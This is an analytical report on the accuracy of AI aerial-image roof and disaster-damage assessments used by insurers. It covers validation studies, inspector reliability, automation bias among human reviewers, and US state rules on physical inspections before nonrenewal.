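These results are good, but the task was easier than it sounds because about 78% of the buildings in the Eaton data that Trivedi and colleagues used had significant damage. A program that called every building damaged would have been right about 78% of the time. Their model cut the error rate from about 22% to about 6%, which is a real achievement but a much smaller improvement than cutting it from the 50% expected from a coin toss.

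Partly damaged houses hardly affect these scores, because only 108 of the 8,677 Eaton buildings had minor or major damage. Trivedi and colleagues' model, which sorted buildings into all five classes, agreed with the inspectors on 88.7% of them. Misjudging all 108 would have lowered that figure by little more than one percentage point. Ward-Baranyay and colleagues left out the intermediate classes. The studies show that software can tell a burnt house from a standing one, but not whether it can grade damage to a house that is still standing, which is closer to what an insurer needs to know about a roof.

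Light damage may not be visible from above at all, because overhead images show very little of a building's walls. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) used AI models to classify street-level photographs taken after both fires. Signs that a house belonged in the "affected" class included blistered paint, soot on the window frames and charred beams.

The overall scores also hide a choice between missed losses and false alarms. Ward-Baranyay and colleagues set their threshold so that the software would classify 10% of undamaged houses as destroyed. Their totals imply that it then caught about 83% of the destroyed houses.

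ICEYE claims a much lower false-alarm rate. Its *Beyond 99% Precision* reports that 99% of the buildings the company listed as destroyed really were, and that it found 95% of the destroyed buildings in the Eaton area and 91% in the Palisades. The building counts imply overall scores of 96% and 94%, so the published figures are at least consistent with one another. The figures also imply that ICEYE listed about 50 standing buildings in the Palisades as destroyed and about 460 destroyed buildings there as standing.

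An ICEYE manager says that such precision lets organisations act without waiting for confirmation. That seems right for an insurer that wants to pay people early when their houses are destroyed, since a false alarm mostly costs the insurer. But an insurer that refused claims because the map showed a house still standing would wrongly refuse several hundred owners.

Two other studies of the same fires did not measure their results against the field records. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) used free European satellite images with 10-metre pixels, compared its Palisades map with CAL FIRE's by eye, and called the correlation excellent. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) took its reference labels for Los Angeles from Microsoft's image-based damage maps, after experts had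 corrected them. Either method may work well, but neither study shows how often an inspector at the house would have disagreed.

### Storm damage and the missing 29%

Storm damage is more relevant to roof letters because much of it is partial. Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels from satellite and drone images of 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Each pixel covered 30 to 80 centimetres in the satellite images and 2 to 5 centimetres in the drone images. The two sets of images were taken within days of each other, so repairs and clean-up should explain little of the difference between the labels. People assigned both sets of labels using the same damage scale, and the satellite labellers never saw the drone images.

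The satellite and drone labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings. This is a lower bound because most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and a building counted as agreeing if any of its satellite labels matched the drone label. The disagreement rate was 32% with the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight and 36% with the least favourable image.

Most of the disagreement was about buildings that were damaged but not destroyed. The drone and satellite labellers counted similar numbers of destroyed buildings, but the satellite labellers missed much of the lighter damage. The scale's "minor damage" class includes discoloured and missing tiles, which insurers also look for at renewal. Among the buildings that the drone labellers put in this class, the satellite labellers marked 132 as undamaged for every 100 they marked as having minor damage.

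Manzini and colleagues do not conclude that the drone labels were right, even though the drone images were much sharper. They had no field inspections for these buildings, and floodwater can ruin a house without leaving any mark visible from above. The labeling also took careful review, with a committee changing 23.9% of the satellite annotations before the comparison. The study does show that two careful readings of the same house can differ because of the image alone, and a model trained on one kind of image will miss damage that kind of image doesn't show.

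Most of the disagreements were cases where coarse images hid damage that sharper ones showed. These are false negatives if the drone labels are right, whereas the owners disputing nonrenewals complain of false positives. Sharper images might therefore reveal more real defects and lead to more nonrenewal letters, without preventing mistakes such as reading a stain as decay.

Direct comparisons with inspectors are scarce and cover fewer buildings. The largest that Manzini and colleagues found covers 830 buildings, which an earlier team had matched to inspectors' damage grades. That team's software achieved an average precision of 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the team converted the grades into "damaged" and "undamaged". Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds, so 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the flagged buildings were damaged. The team couldn't match 79 of its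 original 909 inspection records to a building, and it allowed a record to apply to any building within 20 metres, which in a dense street could easily include the house next door.

Errors can have severe consequences even when people interpret the images. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on Lake Charles, Louisiana, after Hurricane Laura. Officials there had accepted drone images as a substitute for visits, but people misread the images, and repairable houses were demolished at great cost to the owners and the agencies. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

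### A new place or a different picture

A model usually performs best on images like those it learned from. The Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles are a fairly easy test of this, because they burned in the same week, about 40 kilometres apart, and the same type of sensor photographed both. Trivedi and colleagues' model scored 91.8% on Palisades buildings when trained on other Palisades buildings, and 90.5% when trained on Eaton instead. With all five damage classes, the same change lowered the score from 86.3% to 83.9%.

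Those are small losses, and a move from a Californian fire to a hurricane in Florida would probably cause larger ones. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes a satellite system built for a Mississippi tornado and lists the differences in damage between disasters as one of the main obstacles. The Copernicus study found that localised damage, such as hurricane damage, was harder to detect than damage in many other disasters. Similarly, Blier-Wong says that patterns insurance models learn elsewhere can fail in the portfolio where the insurer wants to use them.

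Tingzon and colleagues tested their photograph-only roof models on drone images of 373 buildings in a village in Dominica. Although these images were much sharper than the training images, the scores fell only slightly, from 89% to 86% for roof shape and from about 91% to 90% for roof material. But the training images also came from Dominica and had the same classes of roof, so the result is little evidence that a model trained on asphalt shingles could grade clay tiles accurately.

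Changing the sensor can affect results far more than changing the location. On the Eaton buildings, Trivedi and colleagues scored 93.9% with one infrared band but only 66.1% with another, which thick smoke blocked. Calling every building damaged would have scored higher than 66.1%. Saving the Palisades images in a file format with fewer shades of grey also reduced the score, from 90.5% to 86.3%.

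Extra detail didn't always help, either. The aircraft's full-resolution images did worse than its quickly assembled mosaics, at 88.7% against 91.8%, possibly because they were more distorted and lined up less well with the buildings. The quick mosaics were initially out of place by 12 metres on average, enough that the software could measure the heat of a neighbouring house instead. Staff corrected them by hand, sometimes using as many as 200 reference points.

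Comparing images from before and after an event adds a risk of misalignment. When Ward-Baranyay and colleagues subtracted a pre-fire image from the post-fire one, accuracy fell to about 81%, because the pixel sizes and positions didn't quite match. DamageMap, an earlier wildfire system described by NVIDIA, avoids the need for closely matched pairs by using one model to find the buildings in any earlier image and another to detect damage in the new one.

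There is little public data on how seasons affect roof grades, although CAPE advertises its latest version as more consistent across seasons. The hurricane study gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary new image can change the answer. When two satellite images showed the same building, the labels differed in 7.4% of cases, even though people had reviewed those labels together to make them consistent.

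### Whose houses get the errors?

All these figures are averages, with no breakdown by neighbourhood, tree cover or age of housing. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether errors fall more heavily on some owners than on others.

Automated assessments may treat some properties unequally. If the building outlines omit a mobile home, software that works from those outlines will never assess it. The owner avoids a false finding about the roof, but the home may also be missing from the damage map after a fire. Trees may also cause unequal treatment. Indiana's regulators objected that owners could pay more because branches hid their roofs. Terrain may affect accuracy too. Trivedi and colleagues found more distortion where the ground was steep, and ICEYE had to take images of the hills around Los Angeles from several angles to reduce its false positives.

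Flags on old houses could be correct more or less often than flags on newer ones. More old houses have worn roofs, so a larger share of the flags should be correct. But old streets also tend to have taller trees, and old roofs have more patches and stains that don't necessarily mean a leak, both of which could cause false flags. Measuring the difference would require on-site results for each group of houses, including houses that the software had passed as sound.

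### What vendors' validation claims measure

CAL FIRE's inspections are a proper reference for ICEYE's claim because the inspectors worked independently of the company. But ICEYE did the scoring itself, and it scored the last of its 12 data releases for each fire. It released its first maps within about a day, when some buildings that looked intact had not yet burned. A user who acted on those maps would have had a higher error rate than 99% precision suggests.

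ICEYE's later summary, *Wildfire intelligence when it matters most* (2026), gives accuracy figures only for Eaton, the better of the two results. It also reports a "balanced accuracy" of 97%, which it defines as the average of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy normally means the average of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity. The published numbers imply that ICEYE would do well by that measure too, but buyers can't directly compare its 97% with a competitor's balanced accuracy calculated the usual way.

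Sellers of roof scores mostly offer another kind of evidence, based on insurance claims. For example, CAPE's loss ratios were four times as high for its worst grade as for its best. Verisk puts 38% of American homes in its "moderate to poor" roof group. *How Data Driven Roof Insights Are Helping Carriers Better Manage Property Risk*, a sponsored article in Carrier Management, reports that these homes have about 60% higher loss costs than homes with good roofs. The vendors chose the data for these comparisons, which tested how the scores relate to claims. That is useful to an insurer setting prices, but the comparisons didn't require anyone to inspect the roofs in person.

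CAPE Analytics counts historical claims as part of the "ground truth" on which it trains. Claims are a poor substitute for inspections because a rotten roof can get through a calm year without a claim, and a hailstorm can lead to a large claim on a new roof.

Very different error rates can produce similar gaps in average losses. In this invented example, an insurer sees almost the same gap whether all of its findings are true or most are false.

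| | Every flagged roof is worn | Most flagged roofs are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Worn roofs among those flagged | 100% | 40% |
| Worn roofs among the rest | 0% | 6% |
| Average yearly loss on a sound roof | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average yearly loss on a worn roof | $1,600 | $3,000 |
| Average yearly loss, flagged homes | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| Average yearly loss, other homes | $1,000 | $1,120 |
| Gap between the two groups | 60% | 61% |

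In the right-hand column, the score still helps the insurer predict its total costs, but 60% of the owners who received a letter about a worn roof would have a sound roof.

Unless the comparison is between homes in the same area, houses with poor roof scores may have higher losses partly because they are in stormier places. Verisk notes that roofs tend to be in better condition in the western United States than in the east, where the weather is more variable.

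Images can even help predict losses whose cause they don't show. Blier-Wong describes research in which street-level photographs improved predictions of how often homes would have sewer backup claims. The photographs presumably showed features associated with old pipes or poor drainage, such as the style of the houses. That association would not give an insurer a basis for telling a particular owner that their drain was broken.

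The share of roofs that a vendor gives low grades also depends heavily on where it sets its cutoffs. CAPE rates about 21% of American roofs as Severe or Poor, while Verisk's moderate-to-poor group is nearly twice as large. The grades mean different things, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But without inspections of the same roofs, an outsider can't tell which vendor's cutoff better separates roofs that need work from roofs that don't.

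### Why disputed cases can't give the error rate

Insurers do check some findings, when an owner objects or when they send an inspector. These cases aren't typical, so their overturn rate isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate for all findings.

Disputes can't establish how often assessments are wrong unless we also know how many owners with good grounds did not object. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 letters about worn roofs and 300 of them are wrong. Of the 300 owners with sound roofs, 40% object and win. Of the 700 with worn roofs, 5% object and lose. The insurer has handled 155 disputes and overturned 120 findings. A consumer group could report that 77% of the findings were wrong, and the insurer could answer that it had to correct only 12% of its letters, although the true figure is 30%.

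Some owners don't contest wrong findings. They may be unable to afford a roofer's report, assume that the insurer knows better, or switch to another company. Others contest correct findings because a complaint costs far less than a new roof. Complaints to state regulators, like The San Francisco Standard's interviews, therefore can't show whether the error rate is 3% or 30%.

Routine inspections have a similar bias. Verisk's *Capturing the Flavors of Roof Risk with Reliable Data* reports that insurers inspect only 10% of properties. An insurer that sends inspectors to the homes with the worst scores will probably check the most obvious findings, so the overturn rate will be lower than it would be for borderline roofs. Sending them mainly to uncertain cases will raise the rate. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive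 examination.

The problem is greater for false negatives, because few people complain when an insurer rates their roof too favorably. Checking only flagged roofs measures precision but not sensitivity, however many are inspected.

No insurer or regulator seems to have published an overturn rate for image-based nonrenewals, though a state filing could contain one. Some of the data needed to calculate one probably exists. CAPE Analytics' *Insurance Case Study*, which describes its work with CSAA (the insurer that dropped Picos and Van Kuren), says that in-person inspections can verify flags such as missing shingles, tarpaulins and discoloration. An insurer that keeps the results of these inspections could count how often its inspectors disagreed with the image-based assessment. For that count to represent all its findings, the insurer would also have to inspect some homes chosen at random.

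## How reliable are the people who check?

An overturn rate is too generous to inspectors because it treats them as right whenever they disagree with the software. Trained inspectors often grade the same structure differently, and they can miss a small defect even at arm's length. A visit still usually provides better evidence than a photograph, but how much better depends on how closely the inspector looks and what they have already heard about the house.

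### What 49 bridge inspectors reported

Controlled tests in which many inspectors grade the same house roofs are hard to find, and the nearest equivalent concerns bridges. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies did ten tasks on seven bridges. They all had the same tools, including a lift where they needed one, and observers recorded what they did.

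In the routine inspections, inspectors rated the main parts of each bridge on the standard American scale of 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). On average, each part received four or five different ratings. The study's statistical model predicts that 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the ratings follow a normal curve, about one inspector in six will rate a part more than a point below its average. If a part is close to the cutoff for repairs, the decision could easily depend on which inspector the state sent.

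The in-depth inspections often missed the defects they were meant to find. Only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications, according to the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the study. In another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, meaning that its layers had separated. Only six came within five percentage points of the researchers' figure.

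Inspectors' results varied with the light, their eyesight and whether they felt rushed. Comfort with heights seemed to matter in the in-depth inspections. Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge also tended to find them on others.

These numbers don't apply directly to roofs. Roof inspectors should agree more than bridge inspectors, because a house roof is smaller and simpler than a bridge and an insurer usually needs a coarser answer than a grade from 0 to 9. But the bridge inspectors worked under national standards and knew that someone was watching them, whereas the United States has no federal licence for roof inspectors. The study is also 25 years old. The finding that probably applies best to roofs is that inspectors tended to notice widespread deterioration but miss small local defects, where roof leaks often start.

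Clearer instructions might help. The researchers found that inspectors generally didn't assign ratings systematically, and suspected that the grades were too loosely defined. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has a stricter procedure for shingle roofs, in which inspectors record specific defects, calculate their density and use it to derive a condition index. Two inspectors can still count defects differently, but they can compare their records to see where they disagree.

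An imperfect inspector can still be useful. Suppose an AI reports 1,000 worn roofs, 300 of which are actually sound, and an inspector judges 85% of the worn roofs and 85% of the sound roofs correctly. The inspector will uphold 640 findings, of which 595 are correct, so the share of findings that are correct rises from 70% to 93%. The inspector will overturn the other 360, including 105 that were correct, so the 36% overturn rate overstates the AI's 30% error rate.

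The distortion grows as the software improves. If only 30 of the 1,000 findings were wrong, the same inspector would overturn about 171, about 146 of them by mistake. An insurer with very accurate software could therefore be right to distrust a high overturn rate, but it would have to show that its software was that accurate. That requires a better reference than one quick visit, such as two inspectors working separately and a third who settles their disagreements.

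### Hail damage and chance

Inspectors commonly check a roof for hail damage by marking a ten-by-ten-foot square on each slope and counting the strikes inside it that caused "functional" damage, such as a fractured shingle or a serious loss of granules, according to NRCIA, a trade association of roof inspectors. They rarely count every strike on the roof.

Claims Journal's *Hail to High Variance* (2026), an article by a claims consultant, treats each square as a small sample and models the strikes as random. Under that model, if a slope averages λ strikes per square, the chance that one square contains none is e^(−λ), or 5% for an average of three. So an inspector who finds an empty square can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, an average of nearly three strikes per square across the slope.

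Under the same model, two careful inspectors can disagree because they check different spots. Shepard and Gromicko, writing for an association of home inspectors, give eight strikes as a common threshold. Suppose a slope averages exactly eight per square. An inspector who chooses a spot at random and counts perfectly will find eight or more 55% of the time. Two such inspectors would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

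The consultant also points out that real inspectors choose squares where the damage looks worst or access is easiest, and trees or neighbouring buildings can shelter part of a slope. The consultant recommends dividing the roof by exposure and choosing several squares at random within each part. The article is a statistical argument, not a test of working inspectors, but its central point that a small sample can't settle a close case is hard to dispute.

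Inspectors can also agree on the number of marks but disagree about what caused them. Shepard and Gromicko describe disputes among insurers, roofers, home inspectors and owners over whether damage to asphalt shingles is functional. On concrete tiles, the difference between hail damage and footstep damage isn't always clear, according to Mayercsik and Bennett (2022). Broken lower corners are especially hard to attribute because hail, ice or the tile's own expansion could have caused them. An inspector who walks on a concrete tile roof may also add to the damage.

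### Buildings that passed

After an earthquake, inspectors put a green, yellow or red placard on each building to show whether people may use it. A rapid evaluation, done mostly from outside, typically takes 10 to 30 minutes, while a detailed one takes one to four hours.

In Christchurch, New Zealand, inspectors visited the Pyne Gould building the day after the earthquake of September 2010. Claims Journal reported in 2011 that they never went inside, may have stayed only two minutes and summed up the building as "OK". Three senior council officials spent 69 minutes at the Canterbury Television building and went inside. They estimated the damage at no more than 1% and put a green sticker on the door, but they hadn't opened up the walls or looked at the plans. Another earthquake brought down both buildings the following February, killing 18 people in the Pyne Gould building and 115 in the Canterbury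 Television building.

These cases don't measure how often inspectors agree. The inspectors may have described the September damage correctly, since a search for fresh damage won't necessarily reveal a weak design. The Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (2018) explains that the owner was responsible for getting a fuller inspection. The occupants could easily have thought the sticker covered more than the inspectors had checked. An insurer that clears or condemns a roof after a short visit should record which parts the inspector examined, or later readers of the file may make the same mistake.

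### What each kind of inspection can see

Sellers of aerial images claim that the images show what a visit can't. This is true if the visitor stays on the ground. A two-storey house might have eaves six metres up and a roof that rises one metre for every three metres across. A person whose eyes are 1.6 metres above level ground would have to stand more than 13 metres from the eaves to see any of the roof's surface. On a narrow plot, the back slope may not be visible from anywhere on the owner's land.

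| What the check needs to establish | Aerial photograph | Visitor on the ground | Drone flown during the visit | Person on the roof and in the attic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of rear slopes and flat roofs | Broad condition, unless trees hide them | Often not visible | Yes | Yes, if the roof is safe to walk on |
| Right house, present condition | Only if the match and the date are right | Yes, for visible parts | Yes | Yes |
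| Individual hail marks or cracked shingles | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Yes, in the areas examined |
| Loose flashing | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Soft decking or a damp attic | No | No | No | Usually |
| Changes over several years | Yes, if older images exist | No | No | Only through traces such as old repairs |

Images can also show every unobstructed part of a roof at once, whereas a hail inspector on the roof may examine only a few squares, and an archive of images can show when a tarpaulin appeared or a patch began to spread. But an ordinary aerial photograph usually lacks the detail to show individual hail marks, so its wider coverage doesn't solve the sampling problem. A close drone flight might solve it. *Drones are winning over regulators as claims chases 'fewer touches'* (2026), an article in Insurance Business, quotes a claims firm representative who calls drone inspections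 standard practice.

The industry's claim fails for soft decking and loose flashing, which a roofer can find by probing the boards and lifting the edge of a shingle. GISuser's *Reading a Drone Photo of Your Own Roof Before Calling a Contractor* (2026) describes aerial imagery as "a very good targeting tool and a poor diagnostic one". The article promotes a roofing firm, which profits when owners call a contractor, but the distinction is sound. A drone photograph can show that a row of shingles has lifted but not why, and the cause determines whether the owner needs a small repair or a new roof.

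A ground-level visit isn't always better than a photograph. If an insurer sends someone to check a finding about a rear roof slope from the pavement, that person can't see the slope, and can only return without an answer or repeat what is already in the file.

### When the software speaks first

A desk reviewer usually sees the software's finding before forming an opinion. Automation bias can then lead the reviewer to accept a wrong finding (an error of commission) or overlook a defect that the software didn't flag (an error of omission). The false findings in nonrenewal letters are errors of commission if a person reviewed them.

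Most of the useful experiments come from medicine, where people routinely examine images that software has marked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms, much as roof software might mark a stain as decay. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these false-alarm cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group provided only 30 readings per condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

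Wrong suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

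Other studies found much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In about 7% of the assessments, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students).

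Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who is reviewing and how familiar they are with the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing a task from their own field. Among the studies that found the bias, those with experts doing realistic tasks reported much weaker effects than those with online workers, who had little stake in the answers.

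An insurer could reasonably cite this in defence of its underwriters, but they are experts in insurance, not necessarily in roofing. Unless someone tells them which of their past decisions an inspector overturned, they have little chance to learn that certain roof streaks are harmless. Good software may also make them less careful, since a long run of correct flags builds trust, as the first ten mammograms did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

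People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias rates were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. For an insurer, too much distrust means continuing to insure some bad roofs, while too much trust means sending owners false letters.

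The design of the review form can affect reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. When people had to correct any figure they rejected, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy barely changed. A small bonus for the most accurate people made no clear difference. People with a lower opinion of AI caught more of its errors.

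Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. Mistaking algae for decay is like the second kind of error, because a reviewer can see the dark patch and still accept the wrong conclusion. The task used tables, so the percentages won't carry over to roofs, but the results suggest that teaching reviewers what roof defects look like could matter more than asking them to look harder.

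Explanations from the software don't reliably help people correct its mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether software had correctly aligned medical images. Weighted to reflect real conditions, their accuracy was 55% when they worked alone and 68% when they worked with an AI that explained its answers, but they still struggled to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Similarly, a coloured outline around a supposed patch of moss might help a reviewer find the patch but not decide whether it is moss.

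### Why a second look at the same picture isn't enough

Even a reviewer with perfect judgement can't tell from the photograph alone that it shows the neighbour's roof, or one that the owner has since replaced. This limits what a desk review can achieve. Suppose that 30 of 100 findings are wrong. The software misread the image in 12 cases, the image was old or showed the wrong house in 10, and the image didn't show what mattered in the other eight. A perfect reviewer who sees only that image will remove the 12 misreadings, but 18 of the remaining 88 findings will still be wrong. The share of correct findings rises only from 70% to about 80%, and adding more reviewers won't raise it further if they see only the same image.

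The extra signatures could even do harm, because each one makes the file look better supported. A manager may treat the software's assessment and "confirmed by two underwriters" as three pieces of evidence, when all three opinions come from one photograph. Reviewers should routinely seek a second source, such as a permit or the owner's photographs, because a sharp picture of the wrong house would give them no reason to look for one.

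### What makes a check independent

An independent inspector should form an opinion before seeing the AI's score. Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimate influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. Recording that opinion first at least makes any later change visible.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides if they disagree. Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which adds to the cost.

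The result is less encouraging for owners who receive false findings. When the AI was wrong and a person had initially disagreed with it, people who then saw its advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. When an independent tiebreaker decided instead, the wrong answer was rejected only 47% of the time. Using a tiebreaker still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tiebreakers agreed with it far more often when it was right. People tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, even when they hadn't seen its answer.

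Hiding the score therefore can't replace fresh evidence. Insurers might also drop every finding that an independent reviewer rejects, without calling in a tiebreaker. Fewer false findings would then reach owners, but more worn roofs would go unnoticed. Berger and colleagues count both errors equally, but an insurer about to end someone's cover has good reason to weigh them differently.

Small defects are easy to miss, so hiding everything from an inspector would be a mistake. A sensible compromise is to tell the inspector where to look but not what the software concluded, for example "examine the north slope around the chimney" rather than "severe deterioration". The inspector sees the software's finding only after submitting a grade for the roof. Some products show the finding first. Kesteloo, in *SkyeBrowse Measures a Roof and Flags Hail Hits From One Drone Flight*, describes a tool that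 marks suspected hail damage on a 3D model and has the inspector approve or reject each mark. This is quick, but it encourages the inspector to agree, and reviewing the marks won't reveal damage that the software missed.

Putting a person first doesn't guarantee an independent answer either. Tampa Bay 28's *Florida insurance companies embrace AI tools while state considers new regulations* describes how the head underwriter at Patriot Select, a Florida insurer, puts photographs from owners' inspection reports into an AI roof analyser he built. He said that good and bad roofs are usually easy to recognise and that the difficult ones lie in between. The company says that people always make the final decision, but in the difficult cases the underwriter has no firm opinion of his own to set against the score, so the software may in practice decide.

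The inspector also needs the power to overturn a finding, not just to send comments to the department that issued the letter. Overturning a finding should take no more paperwork than confirming it. The results from Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers will reject fewer findings if rejection requires a written justification and approval requires only one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance.

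Time matters too, but a long inspection can still be inadequate. The Canterbury Television inspection lasted more than an hour but didn't include looking behind the walls. A better requirement than a minimum length is that the inspector has time to examine every part named in the finding and can mark a part as "not seen" without losing pay.

The condition on pay is the hardest to meet, because almost everyone who inspects roofs hopes to be hired again. A contractor working for an insurer depends on it for future jobs, which is a reason to find less damage in a hail claim. It can also be a reason to find more damage in a nonrenewal, if the insurer wants fewer policies in the area. The pressure isn't always against the owner, since an insurer that wants to keep good customers gains nothing from a false finding of damage. A flat fee per visit avoids rewarding a particular finding but gives inspectors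 a reason to work quickly.

Roofers hired by owners also have financial incentives that could affect their findings. In a hail claim, the roofer and the owner both gain if the insurer pays for a new roof. A RoofTech Studios press release, *Drones and AI Are Reshaping How Storm Restoration Contractors Compete in 2026*, describes roofers who fly a drone over a neighbourhood in the morning and knock on doors before noon with damage reports that software produced in under a minute. In a nonrenewal dispute, the owner wants to hear that the roof is sound. A roofer who charges for the report has a reason to say it is, but one who hopes to sell a replacement has a reason to side with the insurer.

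Ideally, the inspector would be chosen by neither side, receive the same fee whatever the finding, and be barred from bidding for the repair. Where that isn't practical, both sides' reports should state who paid the inspector and whether the result could bring the inspector more work. Photographs with marked locations would let someone else check the conclusion. The bridge inspectors disagreed even though they had no financial stake in their ratings, so when an insurer's contractor and an owner's roofer reach different conclusions, neither is necessarily being dishonest.

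## What must American insurers do before acting on an aerial image?

No general American rule requires an insurer to inspect a house in person before ending a policy over an aerial image. Each state regulates its own insurance market, and the states that have addressed the use of these images differ on how much checking is needed. Pennsylvania's regulator expects a physical inspection, and New Hampshire's expects one if the owner objects. New statutes in Indiana, Georgia and California entitle owners to information and time for repairs but don't require a physical inspection.

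The firmest demands for inspections appear in regulators' bulletins and notices, which makes them harder to enforce than the statutes. A statute binds insurers directly, while a bulletin or notice explains how a regulator interprets existing laws. To penalise an insurer, the regulator generally has to prove a breach of one of those laws.

Bulletins also came first. Amy Bach, who runs United Policyholders, told a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) that she had counted 14 by June 2026. NCOIL is a group of state lawmakers who draft model laws for their states to adapt. The committee's minutes, *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026), also record what insurers, agents and consumer advocates want from such a law.

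### Where regulators expect a visit

The Pennsylvania Insurance Department published a notice on aerial imagery on 25 May 2024. Its press release about the notice, *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*, tells insurers that when a roof appears damaged in an aerial image, they must physically inspect it to determine the type and extent of any damage. The department had looked into complaints about lost coverage and found that the images often showed only discolouration, streaking or other cosmetic marks. The commissioner said some images "barely identify the structure of the home".

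The department relies on the Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which limits the grounds for ending a policy that has run for at least 60 days. By the department's account, the insurer must state its legal and factual reasons, prove, not just suspect, that the risk has risen substantially, and give the owner a chance to remove the hazard. One photograph of a streaked roof can hardly prove that the risk has risen, so the demand for an inspection follows fairly naturally from the law. The same demand would be harder to justify in a state like Massachusetts, where insurers' own guidelines can exclude a roof for its age.

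The release doesn't specify what counts as a physical inspection. Someone on the sidewalk often can't see the rear slope of a roof, so an insurer might comply by sending a person who never sees the alleged damage. The inspection requirement concerns roofs. An insurer that objects to debris in the yard would still have to prove an increased hazard, but the release doesn't call for a visit.

New Hampshire's bulletin INS 25-016-AB, issued in February 2025, requires insurers to be prepared to follow up an aerial image with a physical inspection, according to the Concord Monitor's *State* (2025). The inspection becomes mandatory if an applicant or policyholder disputes the finding, "even when the insurer believes the aerial imagery to be conclusive". The rule protects applicants as well as existing customers, whereas most of the other rules cover only the loss of a policy.

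This approach costs insurers less than Pennsylvania's because they can skip the visit when the owner agrees that the roof is worn. It also relies on owners to recognise a false finding and object to it.

### Where better evidence is enough

In a March 2024 notice, the Connecticut Insurance Department told insurers not to refuse renewal over natural discolouration or streaking in an aerial image. It now summarises the requirement as evidence of "material degradation or damage" that raises the risk of a claim. A clear drone picture of missing shingles should meet that standard without a visit to the property.

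The standard would rule out a letter that cites harmless algae as decay. Its effect on a roof that is merely old is less clear. The department also tells owners that insurers commonly set eligibility limits of 15 to 20 years for asphalt and similar materials, and a roof can exceed such a limit without any damage. An insurer could argue that age alone raises the risk of a claim. The owner could answer that the notice's standard is degradation or damage, and that age alone is neither.

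The North Carolina Department of Insurance's bulletin 25-B-09, *Use of Aerial Imagery* (2025), covers a wider range of weak images. The department warns that "older or unclear aerial imagery, standing alone, may not be sufficient" to support a nonrenewal. An insurer with concerns should get recent, clear information "through a physical inspection or otherwise". "Or otherwise" means that a new photograph or a roofer's invoice could replace a visit. The department had seen an insurer mistake well-kept flower beds for yard waste because of unclear drone images, an error the owner could have corrected with a phone photo.

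Much of the North Carolina bulletin is advisory. The department "asks insurers to consider" the bulletin's safeguards and calls it best practice to contact the owner before starting a nonrenewal, share the images and accept updated information. But an owner who complains to the department is entitled to view the evidence behind the decision, and the department may act against insurers that use images unfairly or misleadingly.

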